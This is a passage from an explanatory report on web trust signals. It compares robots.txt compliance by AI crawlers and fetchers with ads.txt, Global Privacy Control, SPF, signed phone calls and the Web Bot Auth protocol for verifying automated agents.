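The first group disallows the whole site for GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. The second applies to every crawler that the file doesn't name. These crawlers should stay out of the account pages, except for the help section, which they may visit because the longest matching path takes precedence. They should also wait 30 seconds between requests, although "Crawl-delay" is a common custom but not part of the standard. RFC 9309 notes that such rules "are not a form of access authorization".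 The server will still send the account pages to any crawler that requests them, unless the owner has protected them in some other way.

Most sites have a robots.txt file. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found a valid one at 96.4% of 3,299 reputable news sites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 startup companies' sites in October 2026 and found one at about four in five.

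Search engines had good reasons to obey. They needed to return to the same sites for years, and owners tolerated their crawlers because search results brought visitors. An owner who felt cheated could block the crawler outright, and the engine would lose those pages.

AI companies send websites far fewer visitors per page crawled than conventional search does. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) collects Cloudflare's figures on how many pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor it sends back. The ratio is about 5 for conventional search. In July 2025 it was 38,000 for Anthropic, about 1,100 for OpenAI and 194 for Perplexity, an AI search company. A year later it had fallen below 2,000 for Anthropic and was in the high hundreds for OpenAI. These ratios may be too high, because visits from phone apps often don't record where the visitor came from, and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking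 and charging crawlers. But even a tenth of Anthropic's later figure would be up to 40 times the ratio for search.

### Who bars AI crawlers

News publishers have reacted most strongly. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used a rating service to separate reputable news sites from sites that spread misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. An AI company that obeys these files therefore loses access to a lot of reliable news but very little misinformation.

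Other sites bar AI crawlers less often. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 10.6% of the top million sites barred GPTBot in August and September 2025, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand. Mehri and colleagues got usable responses from 569 startup sites, of which 18 (3.2%) barred a crawler that collects training data and only three barred one that serves AI search. These companies want customers to find them, and their pages are mostly marketing and documentation.

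Only 4.0% of the top million sites barred Googlebot, Google's search crawler. Google supplies roughly 88% of sites' referral traffic, and few owners can do without it. Googlebot also collects pages for Google's AI products. Owners can refuse some of those uses by barring a separate name, Google-Extended, but they can't refuse all of them without disappearing from search.

### Do AI crawlers obey?

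The largest controlled test is *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025). In early 2025, the researchers changed the robots.txt file on a busy university site every two weeks. The first version was the site's usual file, which restricted almost nothing. The second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third limited most bots to one folder, and the fourth barred them from everything. The researchers calculated the share of each bot's requests that followed the rules, and they always counted a request for robots.txt itself as allowed.

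Average compliance across bot types was 62% with the delay, 31% with the one-folder limit and 26% with the full ban. The 62% overstates how much the bots responded to the rule, because many of them already left 30 seconds between requests before it existed. The table shows some of the AI crawlers.

| Crawler | Operator | Had the operator promised to obey? | One folder only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
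| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

Operators that had promised to obey mostly complied more, with Apple as the clear exception. Some violations may come from crawlers using an old copy of the file. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers fetched it at least once a week. The server logs also record only the name a bot gives, which anyone can copy. Compliance with the full ban was 1% among headless browsers, which load pages without displaying them and often hide a scraper's identity.

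The test can't show how the biggest search engines would react to a ban, because the university exempted Googlebot, Bingbot and six others. The crawlers of several smaller search engines, including the Czech Seznam and Huawei's Petal, completely obeyed the full ban. Search crawlers as a group averaged only 19% compliance, weighted toward the busiest bots.

AI assistants also fetch pages when a user asks a question. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested these fetchers between September and November 2026 by asking OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's models about pages on their own servers. They put a tag in each web address to identify the company behind every request, even a disguised one.

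For 99.9% of its page requests, Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour. OpenAI's never requested the file, and the researchers could not trace any request for it to xAI. The xAI fetcher presents itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac and sends a median of six requests per question. The test servers allowed all crawlers, so none of these companies broke a ban. But a fetcher can obey robots.txt only if it reads the file or the company gets the rules some other way. None of the fetchers waited when the servers sent Retry-After, a standard header that tells a client when to try again.

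OpenAI seems to have changed its position. Its ChatGPT-User fetcher obeyed the university's full ban in 2025, and Kim and colleagues recorded a promise that it would respect robots.txt. OpenAI now states that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each request. That argument is partly reasonable, since browsers aren't expected to check robots.txt before opening a page. But a browser shows the page and its advertisements to the person who asked, while OpenAI's fetcher gives the text to a model. Chen and colleagues also found that the company reuses the stored copy to answer other users.

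Network operators report similar evidence, though they sell protection against bots. In August 2025, Cloudflare said that Perplexity was using other crawler names and switching networks to read sites that had barred its declared crawler. Perplexity disputed this. Fetches triggered by users' questions, the traffic least bound by robots.txt, grew more than fifteenfold on Cloudflare's network during 2025.

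Some publishers have stopped relying on the file alone. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of reputable news sites refused to send pages to visitors using the names of two Anthropic crawlers.

### Ads.txt

Advertisers buy much of the space on web pages in automatic auctions. When a visitor opens a page, the browser contacts an ad exchange, which collects bids within milliseconds. Before 2017, a bidder couldn't tell whether a company offering space on CNN's site had any connection with CNN. One fraud operation, Methbot, imitated more than 6,000 well-known publishers and took in about $5 million a day.

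The IAB Tech Lab, which writes standards for the advertising industry, introduced ads.txt in May 2017. A publisher lists its authorised sellers in a text file at the top level of its site. Bashir, Arshad and colleagues (2019), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard*, reproduce CNN's file, which includes these lines:

```
google.com, pub-7439281311086140, DIRECT, f08c47fec0942fa0
pubmatic.com, 156565, RESELLER, 5d62403b186f2ace
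```

Each line names an exchange and an account there. "DIRECT" means the publisher controls the account, and "RESELLER" means it has authorised another company to control it. The last item is an optional identifier for the exchange. If somebody offers space on cnn.com through a PubMatic account that isn't in the file, the bidder's software can fetch the file from cnn.com, see that the account is missing and refuse to bid. To get past this check, the fraudster would have to change the file on CNN's server.

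Writing the file took a few hours, but publishers were slow to start because they had other work and saw little benefit. According to Digiday's *'It can be good to have a big stick'*, only 13% of the 10,000 most popular domains that sell ads had adopted it after 100 days. The share rose to 44% between mid-September and the end of October 2017, while Google was announcing that its advertising products would use the files. From 8 November, Google's buying tools refused any seller missing from a publisher's file, and its exchange stopped selling those sellers' ad space (Bjorke, 2017, *Preventing unauthorized inventory*).

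Companies other than Google were also pushing publishers to adopt the file. Some ad buyers had threatened to drop publishers without one, and the magazine Slate had adopted the standard a few weeks before Google's buying tool began to use it. But one firm that helps publishers set prices in Google's exchange said that 20% of its clients had the file before Google's announcement and all of them had it afterwards.

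Publishers also risked losing sales if they left a genuine seller off the list. Google offered a tool that drafted a file from the publisher's ad traffic for the publisher to correct. It also tightened its rules in stages. A publisher without a file lost nothing at first, much as networks still accept routes that have no RPKI statement. In July 2018, Maurer (2018) announced a setting that let ad buyers avoid sites without the file. This became the default in August 2019 (Cross, 2019, *Google Sets Ads.txt Only as Default on Display & Video 360*).

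Bashir and colleagues measured ads.txt adoption by visiting popular sites repeatedly from January 2018 to April 2019. Among sites that sold ads by auction, the share with ads.txt rose from 46.6% in April 2018 to 62.3% a year later. Among the 100,000 most popular sites overall, it was only about 20%, because many of them sell no ads or sell them without auctions. By late 2025, 31.2% of 7,727 popular US sites had a valid file, but this sample also includes sites with no reason to publish one.

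To see whether buyers obeyed, the researchers traced the chain of companies behind each ad and compared the sellers with the publisher's file. The share of publishers whose ads all came through authorised sellers rose from 46% to 77% in a year. The researchers could not measure how much fraud the standard prevented. Exchanges kept selling ad space that nobody could verify. Only 59% of the sites in the study that sold ads through Google's exchange had the file.

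The files also contain many errors. More than half of the 2,381 seller names that Bashir and colleagues collected did not match any domain they could find. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) describes misleading entries for accounts that the exchange has no record of. Buyers use the files anyway because fake sellers cost them money, and even an imperfect list helps them avoid some fakes.

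### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track and the newer Global Privacy Control are technically almost the same. In both, the user turns on a setting and the browser adds a header to each request. Do Not Track used "DNT: 1" to request that sites not track the user, while Global Privacy Control uses "Sec-GPC: 1" to instruct them not to sell or share the user's data.

The Do Not Track signal dates from 2009. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, explains that every major browser adopted it but no law required sites to act on it. An advertising company that complied would have given up income while its competitors kept theirs, and most companies ignored the signal. An earlier privacy format, P3P, had sites describe their own practices, and some published false descriptions.

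The California Consumer Privacy Act gave Global Privacy Control legal force. The act lets residents opt out of the sale or sharing of their personal information, and businesses it covers must treat the signal as an opt-out. It covers businesses that earn at least $25 million a year, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or get half their revenue from selling such data. A business may still pass data to a service provider whose contract forbids other uses. By November 2025, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey also required businesses to respect the signal, according to *Technical Report* (2025).

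California has punished some violations. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 for ignoring the signal, and Disney later settled under the same act for $2.75 million, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*.

Compliance is nevertheless poor. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, checked 11,708 sites for evidence that they sold or shared data. About a third of the sites that appeared to do so recorded the visitor's choice in a standard format that the researchers could read. Of these, 44% correctly recorded the opt-out in December 2023 and 45% (1,620 of 3,566) in April 2024. So only about 15% of all the sites that appeared to sell or share data demonstrably registered the request, though the others may have handled it in a way the test couldn't detect.

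Recording an opt-out is also easier than acting on it. For *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 popular sites from California in late 2025, first without opting out and then using different opt-out methods. They counted only advertisers, identified from the sites' ads.txt files, because service providers may lawfully keep receiving data. Every opt-out method, including Global Privacy Control, only slightly reduced the advertising material that loaded.

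One reason is that sites rarely pass the user's choice on to advertisers. They are supposed to do this through standard consent records, but 82.7% of the advertisers never received one. This doesn't fully excuse the advertisers, because the browser also includes the Global Privacy Control header in its direct requests to them. But an advertiser may load the same image for users who opt out and handle their data differently, which the researchers could not see.

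Two other tests had similar results. The audit company webXRay examined more than 7,000 popular sites from a California address and found that trackers continued to operate in most cases, PYMNTS reported. WebXRay sells its tools to lawyers looking for privacy violations, so it benefits from finding them. *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* tested 1,811 apps and found the signal largely ineffective. Even after the researchers also switched off the phone's advertising identifier, 338 apps still recorded the user as opted in with one ad network, while 26 recorded the user as opted out.

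The law has improved on Do Not Track, but its penalties are small and rare. In April 2024 alone, Hausladen and colleagues found 1,946 sites that failed to record the opt-out properly, far more than regulators have fined. Users can't see their data being sold, so they seldom know they have grounds to complain. Since January 2026, California has required sites to confirm that they honoured the signal. Grigsby (2026) complains in *GPC Opt Out* that many cookie banners make this confirmation very confusing.

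From January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, will require browsers to offer a setting that sends the opt-out signal. This will make it easier to send for people whose browsers lacked the option, but it doesn't give advertisers any new reason to obey.

### What separates the flags that work

The table treats robots.txt as two cases, because search engines and AI fetchers have different reasons to obey the same file.

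| Flag | Cost to publish | Who checks | Consequence of ignoring it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, for search engines | A few minutes | The search company | Owners may block the crawler, which costs the engine pages | An accepted custom, though the largest engines have not faced a controlled ban |
| robots.txt, for AI fetchers | A few minutes | The AI company | Usually none, unless the site blocks the traffic itself | Anthropic reads the file; OpenAI and xAI do not |
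| ads.txt | A few hours, and lost sales if the list is incomplete | Ad buyers and exchanges | Buyers pay for counterfeit space | 62% of sites with auctioned ads in 2019, and most ads came through authorised sellers |
| Do Not Track | One browser setting | Sites and advertisers | None | Mostly ignored |
| Global Privacy Control | One browser setting | Sites and advertisers | A possible fine in some US states | Fewer than half of the sites measured recorded the opt-out |

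What the checker gains by obeying a flag explains its success better than ease of adoption does, since ads.txt took the most work and did best. An ad buyer who checks ads.txt avoids paying a fraudster, so the publisher and the buyer both want the rule to work. A site that honours Global Privacy Control loses income to protect somebody else. A flag like that needs outside enforcement, and the threat of a fine has so far produced only partial compliance.

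Self-interest may not be enough either. Ad buyers had the same reason to check ads.txt in its first 100 days, when few publishers had written the file. Google made the benefit immediate by acting on the files across a large part of the market. It could do this because it ran both a leading exchange and the tools many advertisers used to buy from it. No company with comparable power backed Do Not Track.

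### What signatures would have changed

Signing a robots.txt file would help as little as signing the shop's agent-permissions.json, because nobody doubts who wrote either file. Signed requests from crawlers would help more, because a site could then allow Anthropic's crawler and refuse an impostor using the same name. But a company that disguises its fetcher as a Mac browser has no reason to sign, and the site, like the shop, can't refuse every unsigned request.

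A signature on ads.txt would also add little, since a buyer can fetch the file directly from the publisher's domain. But an authorised seller can still lie about the visitor's location in an offer, or describe a small banner as a video slot. The IAB Tech Lab designed ads.cert to address this by having companies sign the details of each offer.

Ads.cert was still "sidelined" three years after the idea appeared, the advertising executive Ziaei wrote in a 2020 column, *Ads.cert*. The standard depended on a new version of the auction protocol that didn't work with the old one, so the whole industry would have had to switch together. Large companies also could not show that the change would pay for itself, because nobody could measure the fraud it would prevent. The IAB relaunched the scheme as ads.cert 2.0 in 2021 (The Drum, 2021). Publishers and buyers could start using the plain file one at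 a time, which helps explain why it spread within months.

Do Not Track would have failed even with a signature, because sites understood the request but had no obligation to act on it. Signing Global Privacy Control would prove that a particular browser sent the signal, which is seldom in dispute. Users and regulators need evidence of what the site did next. A signed acknowledgement from the site would help a regulator prove that the company received the opt-out, but it would not show whether the company sold the data anyway.

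## How are trust signals faked, and what does a signature prevent?

A robots.txt file bars crawlers by name, but each crawler states its own name in its requests, and any program can use another crawler's name. Signatures are good at preventing this kind of impersonation. They help much less when a party lies about its own conduct, when a criminal holds a genuine credential, or when so many honest parties omit a signal that its absence isn't evidence of dishonesty. US phone companies have been signing calls for about five years and still have all three problems.

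### Copied crawler names

The security company GreyNoise uses sensors to record automated scanning of the internet. Its *Threat actors posing as AI crawlers* (August 2026) described scanners that used the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies while searching for files of passwords and access keys. Six of the names came from the same 824 IP addresses. PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* (2026) adds that the false ClaudeBot name matched Anthropic's exactly. None of the impostors' addresses was on the lists that the companies publish for their crawlers. The scanners also used the name Google-Extended in 263,849 sessions, although no real crawler sends that name because it is only a label for robots.txt files.

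Estimates of how often bots impersonate known crawlers vary widely. In early 2025, Kim and colleagues assumed that if over 90% of a bot's traffic came from one network, requests in its name from other networks were probably fake. By that test, 33 of 9,103 Googlebot requests to their university's site (0.4%) were suspect. The method misses impostors who rent servers on the same network as the real crawler. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) compared requests with the operators' published details over two weeks in July 2025 and judged 5.7% of requests under 16 AI crawlers' names to be fake. DataDome's *AI Traffic Report*, from early 2026, gives PerplexityBot the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4%.

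HUMAN's total depends almost entirely on OpenAI's ChatGPT-User fetcher. About 2 million requests a day under that name, or one in six, came from outside OpenAI's published address ranges, mostly from the same Microsoft network as the genuine ones. Some of these may not be fakes. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), a study of one site's logs, found that unverified ChatGPT-User requests matched verified ones almost one to one and were probably second log entries for the same fetches. The three suspicious addresses HUMAN gives as examples also end in zero, which happens when logging software blanks the last part of an address for privacy. On the other hand, HUMAN's suspect requests stayed close to 2 million a day while the genuine ones varied between 9 and 12 million, whereas duplicates would have risen and fallen with them. For most crawlers, a few percent seems a fair estimate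 of the share of requests that are faked. HUMAN and DataDome both sell protection against bots.

Few sites check whether a crawler's name is genuine. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) tested 4,705 sites in October by visiting them under various copied names, and 21.6% refused the false search crawlers. Refusals of false AI crawlers are harder to interpret because a site may bar the real ones too. Googlebot is a better test, since few site owners want to block the real one. Among 2,047 sites outside the 10,000 most popular, 10.4% refused a false Googlebot and 3.5% refused a bot with an unknown name, so at most about a tenth of those sites seem to have checked whether Googlebot was genuine.

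If the real crawler signs every request, a site can refuse any unsigned request that uses the crawler's name. A site can also check requests against a list of the crawler's addresses, which would have exposed all 824 of GreyNoise's impostors, but these lists go out of date. In one August 2026 update, Apple added 4,656 addresses for its crawler, about two thirds of the new total. An operator can keep the same signing key when its addresses change.

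Either check only prevents misuse of the name it covers, so a scanner that can't pass as ClaudeBot can still pass as Chrome. The software behind the impostors GreyNoise reported used more than 1,500 names in 90 days, most of them belonging to ordinary browsers.

### Sites that described themselves falsely

From 2001, Microsoft's Internet Explorer looked for a "compact policy" written in P3P, the privacy format mentioned earlier. This was a row of short codes summarising what a site did with personal data. By default, the browser blocked cookies from outside companies, such as advertisers, that did not send a satisfactory policy. These companies needed their cookies to work, so they had to send a policy the browser would accept.

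*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) examined compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. Some were typing mistakes, but thousands of sites used identical invalid policies that online advice had recommended for getting past Internet Explorer's cookie blocking. Under the browser's default settings, 98% of the invalid policies left cookies unblocked, because it ignored codes it didn't recognise. Google later sent a policy that began "This is not a P3P policy!", which the browser also accepted.

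These figures include only faults that software can detect. A site that sold its visitors' data could have passed the researchers' test by falsely denying this in a correctly formed policy.

Signing the policies would have made no difference to the browser, because each one came directly from the company it described and its authorship was not in doubt. A signature could have helped a regulator prove later that the company had made the claim. Microsoft could refuse cookies, just as Google could refuse ad sellers missing from ads.txt. But Google's tools could compare a seller's account with the publisher's list, while Internet Explorer had nothing to compare a privacy policy with. A website would have the same difficulty checking an agent's declaration that it is shopping for one person.

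### Genuine credentials in the wrong hands

A spammer who owns a domain can also publish an SPF record that lists their own machines as its authorised senders. Mori, Takahashi and colleagues (2011), in *How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?*, looked up the SPF records of 66,356 domains on a blocklist of spammers and found that 37% had one, compared with 58% of the world's 500 most popular sites. Some spammers authorised every address on the internet, which lets infected home computers anywhere pass the check.

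The researchers also applied SPF to a month of mail at one company, where commercial software had already sorted spam from legitimate messages.

| SPF result | Share of 1.57 million spam messages | Share of 2.34 million legitimate messages |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 11% | 46% |
| Fail or soft fail | 12% | 8% |
| Neutral | 1% | 1% |
| No valid record | 75% | 45% |

A pass was some evidence that a message was legitimate, since legitimate messages passed about four times as often as spam. Still, about one in seven of the messages that passed was spam. The figures leave out a good deal of spam because the company had turned away many messages from infected computers before this stage.

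Criminals adopted website certificates in the same way. PhishLabs, a security company, found HTTPS on about a quarter of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017, 49% a year later and 84% at the end of 2020. Most legitimate sites had it by then, and a fake bank site without it would have triggered browser warnings. The certificates were valid for the criminals' own domains.

TRUSTe let websites that met its privacy standards display its trust seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman checked certified sites against independent safety ratings and found that TRUSTe-certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Edelman argues that TRUSTe did little to verify applicants, so its seal appealed most to sites that had trouble winning trust in other ways. BBBOnLine, a rival with somewhat stricter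 requirements, did better. A digital signature would have stopped sites from copying a seal, but the untrustworthy certified sites in Edelman's comparison had all obtained theirs properly.

A verified name is still useful if the checker remembers how its owner behaved. Mori and colleagues suggest combining SPF with a blocklist, so that when a message passes SPF for a listed domain, the receiver can be confident that it is spam and was not sent by a forger abusing an innocent domain. This works less well because a spammer can replace a domain for a few dollars.

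### Why a missing signal proves so little

In the same company's mail, 75% of spam and 45% of legitimate messages came from domains without a valid SPF record. A missing record therefore multiplied the odds of spam by 75/45, or about 1.7. Spam made up 40% of the sorted messages, so a missing record raised the chance of spam to only about 52%. Refusing all such mail would have blocked more than a million legitimate messages that month.

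Suppose instead that domains with valid records had sent 95% of the legitimate mail and spammers had behaved as before. A missing record would then multiply the odds of spam by 75/5, or 15, and raise its probability to about 91%. The signal would be the same, but its absence would be stronger evidence of spam because so few honest senders would lack it.

Signatures can't speed up adoption, because a checker has nothing to verify in an unsigned message. Either honest parties have to adopt the signal first, or a gatekeeper has to set a date after which it will refuse anything unsigned.

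### Signed phone calls in the United States

Caller ID is as easy to forge as an email's From line. The TRACED Act of 2019 required US phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a system that signs the caller's number. Olivia Trusty, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, wrote in May 2026 that the companies had been deploying it for roughly five years (*Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, 2026).

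The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains how call authentication works. The phone company that puts a call onto the network adds a signed token to the call's setup message. The token contains the company's name, the caller's number and a letter known as the attestation. The recipient's phone company fetches the public key and checks the signature. Eleven approved authorities issue the certificates, and only to companies the scheme's administrator has authorised.

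The letter states how much the signing company knows:

- **A:** it can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- **B:** it can identify its customer but has not verified the link to the number.
- **C:** it has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad.

The signature proves which company chose the letter, but the letter's accuracy depends on the honesty and care of that company, which earns money from carrying the call.

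Many calls still arrive without a signature. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls were signed on arrival, the highest share so far. TransNexus sells call-authentication software, and its data cover calls that hundreds of its customers received from other companies. Calls with an A-level attestation made up 33.8% of the total, up from 28.2% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025). According to TNS (2026), which sells call analytics, 85% of traffic between seven of the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones.

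Signatures also get lost because they travel only over networks that use internet protocols. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2025* (2025) attributes the losses to older equipment that many calls still pass through. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for competing carriers, complained to the FCC that these losses waste its members' work on signing. TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately route calls through old equipment to remove the signature that would identify them.

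Robocalls, or automated calls, are signed almost as often as other calls. TransNexus found that in August 2026 they made up 3.2% of all calls, 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. Multiplying the rate for each letter by the share of calls with that letter gives 0.338 × 1.6% + 0.057 × 3.8% + 0.080 × 7.8%, so robocalls with one of the three letters were about 1.4% of all calls. Dividing by 3.2% suggests that around 43% of robocalls carried a letter, compared with 47.5% of all calls. This rough estimate assumes that the 3.2% includes unsigned calls, and it leaves out some signed calls for which TransNexus gives no letter.

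For illegal calls, the share may be higher. An industry group traces suspicious calls to their source, and the originating company had signed the call in 65% of its 2025 cases, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. Those cases are a sample of suspected illegal calls and may not be representative. The FCC quotes another company's estimate that 48% of illegal calls carry an A.

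The letter carries some information, since robocalls are much rarer among calls with an A than among those with a C. But in August, the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls put an A on 71% of the calls they signed. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 calls with forged numbers that played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Carriers are often careless too. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of their calls from invalid numbers, while some of the largest gave one to about 8%.

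The signatures help investigators find who vouched for a call, but that matters only if somebody then acts. One firm told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, so the main offenders seem to be identifiable. Yet the *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026), from STI-GA, the body that governs the scheme, describes a review that identified only 52 companies for possible removal and led to few removals.

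In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter rules that would require phone companies to investigate the companies whose calls they accept, and to meet set standards before giving a call an A rating. They would also have to refuse unsigned calls that reach them over internet-based networks. That last rule would give a missing signature a clear consequence, though a dishonest company could still sign its calls.

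### Flags and signed signals compared

| Failure | With a flag | With a signed signal | What the checker also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Anyone can copy the name, and the checker has to compare addresses with a published list | The copied name fails, if the checker refuses unsigned requests that use it | A way to know which operators always sign |
| False statements about oneself | A site can publish a false policy, as many did with P3P | The statement is just as false, but its author can't easily deny having made it | Something to compare the statement with, and a penalty for lying |
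| Bad actors with genuine credentials | Spammers publish valid SPF records for their own domains | Phishing sites get valid certificates, and robocallers' phone companies sign with an A | A record of past conduct, and quick removal of offenders |
| Missing signals | Absence means little while many honest parties have not adopted the flag | Absence means just as little, and some networks lose the signature on the way | Adoption by nearly all honest parties, or a gatekeeper's deadline |

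## How can an AI agent prove who runs it, and how many do?

The signature on a phone call identifies the company that put the call onto the network. Website owners similarly want to know who runs their automated visitors, but for most of the web's history they have had to infer it from weaker clues. Since 2025, some operators have signed their agents' requests with Web Bot Auth, a protocol that engineers from Cloudflare and Google are developing at the IETF. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta all sign some of their traffic, but there is no public data on how much.

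### User-agent text, address lists and reverse DNS

The user agent, the name a program gives in its web requests, is easy to copy, as the false ClaudeBots showed. Honest operators have trouble with it too. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the protocol, points out that an agent built on Chrome's engine may need to present itself as Chrome so that pages display properly. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler List Q3 2026* (2026) reports that only 67 of the 95 AI bots in Cloudflare's directory on 1 October 2026 sent an identifiable user agent.

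The lists of IP addresses that operators publish go out of date, and they are weak evidence when agents run on rented cloud servers. The cloud company publishes the same addresses as its own, and little ties them to the operator renting them. An operator could buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may have a bad reputation from previous owners.

With reverse DNS, the site looks up the name attached to the visitor's IP address and checks that the name belongs to the operator's domain. It then looks up that name to check that it leads back to the same address. An impostor can attach a false name to an address it controls, but it will fail the second lookup because the real operator controls the records for its own domain. This works well for a company like Google that runs its own network, but less well for an operator that rents its addresses, because those usually carry the cloud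 company's name.

Each site could give each agent a password, but Cloudflare rejected this in its original proposal because developers would have to maintain a separate one for every site their bots visit.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth resembles DKIM, except that the operator publishes its public key in a key directory, a file on its website, instead of in the DNS.

Suppose a company runs a shopping agent from agent.example.net. When the agent opens a page in a shop's catalogue, it might send this request (the key identifier and signature are shortened, and the long line is split):

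```
GET /catalogue/shoes HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example.com
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example.net"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796461200;expires=1796461260;
    keyid="poqkLGiy...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

The Signature-Agent line gives the location of the operator's keys. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, here the method (GET), the shop's domain, the page's path and the Signature-Agent entry. The two long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970, and they limit the signature to one minute from 9:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. The "keyid" is a digest of the public key, and the tag distinguishes these signatures from those made for other purposes.

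To produce the signature, the agent's software writes out the covered parts in order and signs the resulting text:

```
"@method": GET
"@authority": shop.example.com
"@path": /catalogue/shoes
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agent.example.net"
"@signature-params": (the list, times, keyid and tag from above)
```

The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, then checks the request:

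1. It confirms that the signature has not expired.
2. It fetches the directory from agent.example.net/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory, unless it has a recent copy.
3. It finds the key whose digest matches the "keyid".
4. It rebuilds the text from the request it received and tests the signature against it with the public key.

If someone has changed the path, the rebuilt text differs and the test fails. An impostor who names agent.example.net but signs with a different key also fails, because the operator's directory doesn't contain that key. If the impostor names their own domain, the signature is valid but ties the request only to that domain, like the forger's valid DKIM signature for example.net.

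Meunier and Major classify a request as verified, invalid or unverified. A request is unverified when the checker couldn't get the key, perhaps because the operator's website was down. They recommend sending unverified requests through the site's usual bot checks instead of treating them as genuine or fake.

The example covers more than the draft requires, which is only the shop's domain and the agent's own Signature-Agent entry. Anyone who obtained a signature covering only those two, for example from a server log, could attach it to any other request to the same shop, including an order, until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. According to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether it has already seen a signature.

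Checkers keep copies of key directories to avoid fetching one for every request. If a thief steals a private key, the protocol has no way to revoke it, so the operator can only delete the key from its directory and wait for the copies to expire. If checkers keep copies for 24 hours, as in the draft's example, a site that fetched the directory an hour before the deletion could accept the thief's signatures for another 23 hours. Checkers also shouldn't discard their copies when the directory is unreachable, because one outage would then disable all of an operator's keys.

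### What a valid signature leaves open

The details of an order are usually in the body of a request, which the signature doesn't cover unless the agent adds and signs a digest of it. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. Without a signed digest, a service that passes the request along could change an order from one pair of shoes to ten without invalidating the signature.

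Dishonest operators can sign too, and like spammers they can replace a domain that has a bad reputation. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. They designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

The signature also doesn't identify the user or show what they asked for. The draft leaves out authorisation and delegation, and it advises against keys tied to individual people because sites could use them for tracking. A site therefore sees all the customers of one assistant as a single visitor. If one customer tests stolen card numbers, the site may have to choose between blocking everybody who uses that assistant and accepting the fraud.

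Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026) describes this loss of visibility. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that a new "Hashed User ID" lets sites act against one account behind a shared agent. A coalition of unnamed members also plans to take agent identity to the IETF.

In a separate scheme, a site can issue Private Access Control Tokens to people it already knows from a login or past purchases, as Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* explains. Google, Shopify and several browser makers backed the scheme in June, according to Montti's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (2026).

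Web Bot Auth also lacks an equivalent of DMARC's "reject" policy. The draft gives an agent's operator no way to announce that it signs all its requests, and Meunier and Major write that a site can't learn anything about the sender from a missing signature. An impostor can therefore still pass as an agent by copying its name, unless the site knows from another source that the agent's operator always signs.

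### From proposal to working-group draft

Cloudflare published its proposal on 15 May 2025, and on 1 July it began accepting signatures as a way to verify bots. The IETF approved a working group's charter on 23 October 2025. The group's specifications were due by 30 April 2026, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, but the group did not adopt a draft until 1 September.

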